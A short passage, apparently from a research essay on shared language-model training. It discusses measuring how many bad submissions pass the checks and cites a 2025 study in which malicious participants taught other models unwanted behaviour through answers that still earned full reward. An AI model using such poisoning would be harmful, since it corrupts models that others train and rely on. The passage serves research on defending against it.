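Researchers evaluating such a system would need to know how many bad submissions pass the checks, how many honest ones fail, and how much damage the accepted bad ones do. Return alone may not reveal that damage. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that malicious participants in shared language-model training can teach the other models unwanted behaviour through answers that still earn full reward.
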